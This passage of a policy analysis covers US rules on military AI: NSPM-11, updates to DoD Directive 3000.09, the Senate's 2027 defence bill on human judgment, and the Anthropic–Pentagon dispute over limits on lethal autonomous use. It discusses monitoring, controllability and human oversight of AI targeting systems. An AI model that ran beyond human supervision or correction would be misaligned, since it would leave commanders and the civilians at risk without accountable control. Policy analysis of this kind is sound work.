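Section 2 requires agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly to weapons, this requirement would be tougher than the Directive, which allows officials to approve a radar-hunting drone that nobody can monitor or correct once it has flown beyond radio range.

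On a looser interpretation, corrective action includes reprogramming the next drone after seeing what the first one hit. This interpretation seems more likely to prevail, because Trump's stated aim is to speed up adoption and the strict interpretation would rule out weapons designed to keep working when an enemy jams their radio links.

Section 2 also requires rigorous testing to assure the "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of AI systems. Most of these properties concern whether the software is secure and works with other software. Only reliability, defined as performing as required without failure, has much to do with whether a program can tell a farmer from a militiaman. Even then, it applies only if someone has made that accuracy a requirement.

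#### Accountable commanders

Under section 2(d), commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. The preceding sentences set out the obligations, which forbid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and protect civil liberties and the privacy of Americans. Read literally, the clause does not cover mistakes such as a strike on the wrong building.

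That probably makes little practical difference, because the law of war already holds commanders responsible for their strikes. NSPM-11 also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", so a program cannot be part of it.

The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in NSPM-11, and "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for it.

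#### The White House's reasons

Trump justified the rescission by saying that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", slowed the adoption of AI and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. A White House fact sheet adds that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

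The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit, since the minimum practices added work to every high-impact use. But neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet names a program that the framework delayed. The reasons given for rescinding the framework also fit some rules much better than others. Keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions did not make the Pentagon depend on one supplier, and testing a program before using it to count civilians does not seem ideological.

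### Has the Pentagon updated the Directive?

No new edition appears to be public, three months after the deadline. The Department of Defense may be late, or it may have issued a new edition without releasing it. The department cleared the 2023 edition for public release, but NSPM-11 does not require it to do the same for the next one. Its new targeting doctrine was in force for about two months before Bloomberg reported on it.

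NSPM-11 ordered an update to DoD Directive 3000.09 but did not cancel it, so the 2023 edition stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it. That edition is also the most recent public statement of the human judgment standard, the senior review and its exemptions, and the exclusion that covers most targeting software.

The President gave the Pentagon few instructions about any of these. The update must "ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and it must be consistent with section 2. Hegseth could meet both conditions if he kept the senior review, and probably also if he abolished it. Officials must send the new testing methods to the White House for review before publication, but section 3(a) does not require this for the Directive.

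Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what was being considered in the update. He had not received an answer when he spoke to NOTUS. Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 edition, told the same outlet that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability is a good reason to expect the testing rules to survive in some form. It is a weaker reason to expect the Pentagon to keep requiring approval from three senior officials, because the reviews take up the officials' time and a program manager in a hurry may see them as a delay.

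The Pentagon's budget request adds to that pressure. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced the Replicator drone program, started with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested 240 times as much, about $54 billion, for fiscal year 2027. Many of the drones will be semi-autonomous or exempt, but if even a small share of the weapons need review, the reviewers could have far more work than they have publicly acknowledged.

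#### Extending the Directive to software

The same CSIS paper proposes that the update change the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. It argues that the lethal decision now happens in the software that selects targets, so a definition aimed at drones and missiles leaves that software out.

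The proposed definition would cover an AI agent that sends orders straight to armed drones, so a military service could no longer argue that the agent was only planning software. It would not cover the Maven Smart System as the Pentagon describes its use, because a person approves each target before anyone attacks it. But CSIS also says that the Directive would apply to any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is a much broader test. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two, and only the broader one would bring Maven, the software used in the Iran campaign, under the Directive's testing and training rules.

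The update might go this way, since section 3(a) of NSPM-11 refers to the adoption of "AI systems" and not just weapons. This is weak evidence, though, because the same sentence gives the Directive's title as "Autonomy in Weapon Systems".

#### A new edition every year?

The yearly review is the clearest change so far. The previous gap between editions was ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months, which is a reason to revise it often.

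But weapons take longer than a year to build. If a drone takes four years to go from formal development to fielding, the Pentagon will review the Directive about four times in that period. The officials who consider it for fielding may apply different standards than the officials who approved its design did. NSPM-11 does not specify which edition should govern a weapon already in development. A review need not lead to a new edition, so the problem may be smaller than this suggests.

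### Pressure to approve counter-drone weapons

Hegseth has meanwhile changed the incentives for officials who approve the use of counter-drone weapons. After a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, he signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that requires reviewers to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A corrected copy dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

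Neither account mentions the Directive or suggests that Hegseth amended it. Many counter-drone weapons would not need senior review anyway. Those that require a soldier to approve each target are semi-autonomous, and those that only jam drones fall under the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

An automatic gun is a harder case, because the exemption for guns that defend a base covers only fast or massed attacks. A single small drone hovering over a runway for an hour to take photographs is neither, so a gun meant to shoot at it without an operator's approval would seem to need senior review. An official could still refuse to approve that gun, but might now have to log the refusal as a risk, which would give the official a new reason to approve it.

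Under the November version, the services must also send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. This changes how the reviews are submitted, but the services must still carry them out.

### The missing governance policy

The new policy on AI in national security systems matters more for targeting software than an updated Directive would, unless the Pentagon widens the Directive's scope. Trump told the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards for such systems, to write the policy. They had to consult the relevant intelligence agencies.

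Four days after NSPM-11's release, the Washington privacy group EPIC criticised it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for containing nothing comparable to the framework's prohibitions, high-impact list and minimum practices. That is accurate about the memorandum, but the criticism leaves out the policy that section 3(c) orders, which could restore some of those rules.

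The best public guide to its likely contents is M-25-21, because Trump asked for as much consistency with that memorandum as is "appropriate". M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and ensure that people can oversee it. If the drafters copied these requirements, much of the framework's second tier would return, but the prohibitions would not, because M-25-21 has no list of forbidden uses. The word "appropriate" also means the drafters could decide that hardly any of M-25-21 is suitable for war.

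EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens too. The wording also matters for strikes abroad, where most of the people at risk are neither US citizens nor residents. The framework's rule on estimating civilian harm protected them regardless of nationality. The equivalent in NSPM-11 is a remark in the opening section that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", which describes a benefit of AI but imposes no requirement.

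### What replaced each rule

| Rule in the 2024 framework | What now does similar work | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI that estimates civilian harm, and have trained staff oversee it | The Joint Chiefs' collateral damage methodology, the Pentagon's civilian harm policy and its AI Ethical Principles | A condition specific to AI that no Chief AI Officer could waive, and one that also bound other agencies |
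| Keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions | A statement of policy by Congress about carrying out a President's order | The express rule for AI that informs the President |
| Presume real-time biometric targeting to be high-impact | The law of war and rules of engagement; the Directive if the software is in a weapon | The presumption and the checks that followed from it |
| Presume classifying a person as a threat to be high-impact | The law of war and rules of engagement | The presumption and the checks that followed from it |
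| Assess risks, and have someone independent evaluate the AI | A general duty to test in NSPM-11, and the methods ordered in section 5(f) | The weighing of benefits against risks, and the independent evaluator |
| Train operators and reduce overreliance | The curriculum ordered in section 5(c); the Directive's training rules for weapons | The duty to assess operators on the particular AI, and any process against automation bias |
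| List high-impact uses every year and publish a count of waivers | Reporting requirements in the governance policy, if officials have issued it | The duty to publish the count |

#### Civilian harm

The Joint Chiefs' procedure and the AI Ethical Principles limit this loss inside the Pentagon, because they still give staff much the same reasons to test a program that counts civilians. But the Pentagon can relax its own policy, while no department could waive the framework's two conditions.

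#### Nuclear weapons

The firmest remaining public text is Congress's policy statement in the defence act for 2025, which supports "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework's rule also applied to informing that decision, and the statement less clearly covers a program that warns the President of an attack. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy contains the same commitment as the framework in nearly the same words, but such a review sets out one administration's policy.

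Older procedures for nuclear command, many of them secret, presumably still put officers between a sensor and the White House, so the rescission does not mean that software can now warn the President by itself. These procedures do not depend on the framework, but the public cannot check whether they address AI.

#### The search for the militia leader

Suppose the crew that used facial recognition to search a city for a militia leader repeated the search after the rescission. The commander must still do what is feasible to verify the target, and the rules of engagement may require a second source. The AI Ethical Principles still apply. If the software is installed in the drone that attacks, the Directive's rules on testing, controls and training also apply.

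No public White House rule now requires the Pentagon to write down why software used in a headquarters is better than an analyst working from a photograph, to have someone outside the project evaluate it, or to have a process to stop its users from trusting it too much.

M-25-21 requires a civilian agency that uses high-impact AI to help decide who receives a government benefit to test the AI and assess its impact, unless the agency obtains a waiver. But the headquarters is under no equivalent White House rule unless the new governance policy contains one. A lawyer would still review the strike, but reviewing one strike doesn't show how often the software is wrong.

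#### Other commitments

The framework had also instructed agencies to follow the Political Declaration on military AI. Rescinding the framework removed that instruction but did not withdraw the US endorsement of the Declaration, which is a separate promise to other countries.

The rescission also removed the sentence deferring to the Directive, so it no longer matters whether the Directive displaced all of the framework's rules for weapons or only some. The Pentagon is now left with the Directive's rules. The arguments that the framework restricted the CIA's autonomous drones no longer hold, and an updated Directive couldn't restrict those drones because it would bind only the Pentagon. The governance policy or the classified annex could do so, though the public would not be able to read the annex.

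## Can Congress or a supplier's contract require human judgment?

Congress could require human judgment by law, but the provisions it has enacted mostly require the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. A supplier's contract can bar the military from putting its AI in such weapons, but only if the Pentagon agrees to the term, and the term covers only that supplier's product. When Anthropic insisted on such a term in early 2026, the Pentagon shut the company out of its supply chain.

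A statute or contract requiring human judgment would be harder to undo than the 2024 framework or the Directive. Trump ended the framework with a signature, and the Pentagon can rewrite the Directive by itself. Changing a statute takes a new act of Congress, and changing a contract normally takes the supplier's consent.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress puts many of its instructions to the military into an annual defence authorisation act. Three provisions in the acts for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 matter here:

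| Provision | What it compels | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1066, 2025 act | Reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, now including their legal reviews | Which weapons officials approve, and by what standard |
| Section 1061, 2026 act | Written notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the Directive | Whether to grant a waiver, and for how long |
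| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2025 act | No specific action; it supports "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision | How officials put the policy into practice |

A notice under section 1061 must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the text, which also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid the duty by replacing the directive.

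But the notice can arrive after the weapon has been used in combat. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives senior review for a drone swarm on 1 March and a unit uses the swarm on 5 March. Congress need not hear about the waiver until 31 March. It could then hold hearings or cut off funding, but too late to prevent the first attack.

Section 1061 also has no effect on a weapon that a service considers exempt from senior review, because an exempt weapon needs no waiver. If the updated Directive abolished the review, there would be nothing to waive, and the section 1066 reports would matter more because they cover approval and deployment in general. Neither section requires the Pentagon to tell the public, so a waiver notice could go unpublished even though it must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex.

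None of the three provisions sets a standard for human judgment, and none covers software that only recommends targets.

### The Senate's bill for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more demanding text as part of its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

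The Directive requires only that systems be designed to *allow* people to exercise judgment, whereas the Senate's version would require people to exercise it. The captain who left a ship's gun in automatic mode for a week would then be accountable under the judgment rule as well as the duty of care.

The bill also lists features that the systems it covers must have:

- operators can supervise the system
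- operators can intervene or end its operation
- fail-safes allow manual control
- the system gives its controllers enough data to monitor it
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

A strict reading of the list would rule out a radar-hunting drone that flies beyond radio range, because nobody could supervise it or call it back. A looser reading would allow the drone if operators could supervise it whenever the link worked and it ended its mission by itself after a set time. The committee probably meant something like the looser reading, since Liang describes the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and quotes its call to "maximize uses" of the technology. But a court or an inspector would start from the wording, which is stricter on this point than anything in the Directive.

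After a mistake, the record-keeping rule could help investigators learn what the system relied on. Recording the data would be easier than recording the logic, because a neural network's reasons for calling a vehicle a launcher may be spread over millions of numbers that no investigator can interpret.

#### Attack planning

According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the standard to targeting decision support, which the Directive does not ordinarily cover. The bill would very likely apply to the Maven Smart System, which recommended targets in the Iran campaign.

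The bill does not define the phrase in this setting either. If a reviewer approved a target after checking only the records that Maven had used, the Pentagon could say that human judgment had gone into the plan, a critic could disagree, and nothing in the reported text would settle the argument. The required features help a little with weapons, but a rule that people must be able to intervene adds nothing for Maven, because they can already reject its recommendations.

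As drafted, the bill would stop the Pentagon from dropping the phrase but let it decide what the phrase means. One reason to leave the phrase undefined is that a definition in minutes or square kilometres could become outdated, and Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the current Directive to be adaptable to new technologies. But the Senate could have addressed this by telling the Pentagon to write a definition, publish it and revise it every year.

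Even so, Horowitz said Congress could make a difference by passing legislation to enshrine "the centrality of the human" in decisions about the use of force.

#### Reviews, tests and incidents

The bill would write the Directive's existing review process into law. This may be the bill's most useful provision, because Hegseth could not then abolish senior review by issuing a new edition of the Directive.

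The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to ensure that weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which is close to what the Directive already requires. Yet this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang points out, and Hegseth had already halved its staff. Congress can assign the office a duty, but without money the office may have to rely on whatever tests the services have already run.

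The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a new incident repository and, according to NOTUS, report incidents to Congress. Near misses are the most interesting category. If a drone locks on to a bus and an operator stops it in time, there is no damage to investigate, and the unit may have little reason to tell anyone. A hundred such reports would show which weapons confuse buses with launchers and how often people catch the mistake.

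A separate provision, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the "retention of essential warfighter skills". Judgment depends partly on those skills. An analyst who has not identified a launcher unaided for two years will probably be worse at noticing when the software misidentifies one.

#### Nuclear weapons

The bill would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which makes it firmer than the 2025 policy statement.

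But unlike the rescinded framework, it would not obviously cover a program that warns the President of an incoming attack, because a warning is not a decision to launch. The committee also left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

#### The Kelly amendment

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, with the words "ultimate human responsibility." Liang traces most of the committee's text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The two accounts are compatible, since the committee drew on both bills.

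The amendment would set a minimum standard for whatever the Pentagon writes next. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that it would effectively override Trump's order to update the Directive, by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That overstates the conflict, because Trump did not order anyone to remove humans and the bill would still permit weapons that select their own targets.

"Ultimate human responsibility" is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for an attack on a target that no person ever saw. The Directive already allows such attacks. If the bill leads anyone to examine a target more closely, the phrase about judgment is more likely to be the reason.

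Kelly himself voted against the bill, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to what he considered a lack of transparency. The committee approved it 18 to 9.

#### The House, and where the bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version a few days earlier, after debates about the Iran war that Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called politically charged. According to Liang, the House text would instruct the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and defers more to the department. The detailed rules would stay in Pentagon policy, where a later Secretary could change them.

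The bill was still pending on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards. No enacted version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the Senate's standard is not currently binding. The two chambers must pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January, or the bill will lapse.

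### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic makes Claude, the language model inside Maven. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the military's version allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

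In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar phrase, "any lawful use", into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also objected on principle, saying that dropping the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

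The two proposed terms, all lawful uses and Anthropic's ban, would often have had the same effect. Agreeing to all lawful uses does not oblige anyone to put Claude in a weapon, and the Directive would still have required senior review of most autonomous weapons built for attack. But the Directive is not a law, and if the Pentagon weakened it, a contract for all lawful uses would allow anything legal that the weaker edition allowed, while Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same.

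#### What the ban could not do

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare had little bearing on targeting decision support. Claude was already in use inside Maven, and Amodei said publicly on 26 February, two days before the Iran campaign began, that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Because people approved the targets, the ban did not require anyone to check whether a building in Minab had become a school.

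The ban would also have been hard to enforce. The district court found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and couldn't change or switch off a model it had already delivered. If a unit had put Claude in charge of a drone swarm without telling Anthropic, the company would have had to learn of it from someone else. It could then have sued or declined to supply the next version.

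#### The Pentagon's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but demanded agreement by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier whose products might endanger military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be labeling the company a danger while treating it as indispensable.

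Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made his formal determination on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that it wanted an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said that his claim about an approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting where the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

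The day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "I think we are very close here." He probably would not have been close to signing with a company he expected to sabotage American forces.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company brought two cases.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic against its designation under a procurement law aimed at an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust, based mainly on Anthropic's public criticism, and the court held that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment.

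The same ruling describes the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". So even if a supplier won completely, the Pentagon could still decline to buy on the supplier's terms. The victory would only prevent the government from punishing the supplier further for refusing.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk, and the judges split two to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic cannot access a delivered model, but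 it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with subversion and deceit, and did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

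Her warning bears directly on whether a contract can require human judgment at all. If companies can be excluded from the whole military supply chain for refusing a term, few will refuse, however much they doubt their own models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

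### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He was negotiating, so his statement is weak evidence of what those vendors' contracts contain. His January order is better evidence of what the Pentagon now asks for. Any developer that has signed the "any lawful use" language has agreed to let the Pentagon choose any use the law allows.

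OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". He runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the customer, so his verdict needs independent support, but whether such safeguards work is a fair question. Unlike Anthropic's contract term, a technical safeguard can block a forbidden use as it happens. It protects human judgment only if it covers autonomous weapons and the Pentagon cannot have it removed.

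### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

Trump's June 2026 memorandum turned part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic into general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums this up as "no 'kill switches'", with contract termination as the backstop.

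Claude would have passed a narrow version of this test, since Anthropic could not interfere with a model after delivering it. A broader version might also cover a contractual right to withdraw the service, or a model trained to refuse certain tasks, since a model that declines to choose human targets in a sense prevents its own use.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". On that description, the rule seems to allow a limit that the Pentagon knowingly accepts when it buys the model. NSPM-11 does not contain the words "any lawful use". The demand that suppliers drop their limits comes from Hegseth's January order, which a later Secretary could withdraw.

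Agencies must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may terminate for default, if the supplier broke its obligations, or for convenience, if the government no longer wants the contract. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by selling through a firm such as Palantir. One refusal to sign a new term would hardly be a repeated pattern, but an agency could still end the contract for convenience.

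Where national security requires it, agency heads can grant exceptions to keep an uncooperative supplier for up to a year. They must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A waiver of the Directive's senior review, which allows the military to field an autonomous weapon that senior officials have not reviewed, has no such time limit.

### Who should set the limits?

Amodei's best argument was that Anthropic knows its own product. He told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from an understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's operational expertise. Armies generally respect this kind of knowledge. A sensible commander wouldn't treat a helicopter maker's warning that the rotor may fail above a certain altitude as a challenge to the chain of command.

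But the supplier's knowledge is incomplete. The Pentagon and outside firms test each new version of Claude before operational use, and Anthropic neither runs those tests nor sees how the military uses the model afterwards. Since the company knows more about the model and the Pentagon more about the mission, there is a strong argument for making suppliers disclose their own test results and known failures, but a weaker one for letting them decide which missions are acceptable.

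Supporters of the government emphasise a different kind of reliability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael's account of the phone call illustrates the problem, because a crew with a missile thirty seconds away cannot call a company in San Francisco for an exception.

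This is a good objection to asking permission case by case. It is much weaker against a fixed ban that everyone knows about before engineers build the weapon, because the Navy would put different software in the gun. Anthropic's ban was mostly fixed, and the call would have mattered only if the Pentagon wanted to go beyond the ban.

The judges who sided with the government worried about the model as well as the company. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic drew a different conclusion from much the same fact. If officers can't predict when a model will refuse an order, they can't be confident about when it will mistake a farmer for a militiaman, which is a reason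 not to let it choose targets alone.

On democratic grounds, the government has a stronger claim than a supplier to set the limits. Voters can remove a President but not a chief executive, and if every supplier set its own limits, the rules for a strike could depend on which company's model had processed the video. A supplier's limits can also change. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the talks, and a company under more financial pressure might have dropped the last two.

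That argument supports Congress more than it supports the Pentagon. No statute now requires a person to approve each target or sets a minimum for human judgment. The law of war still applies, but it limits who may be attacked more clearly than it limits what may choose the targets. Until Congress passes something like the Senate's text, a Pentagon promise to keep to "any lawful use" leaves it following rules on autonomy that are largely its own.
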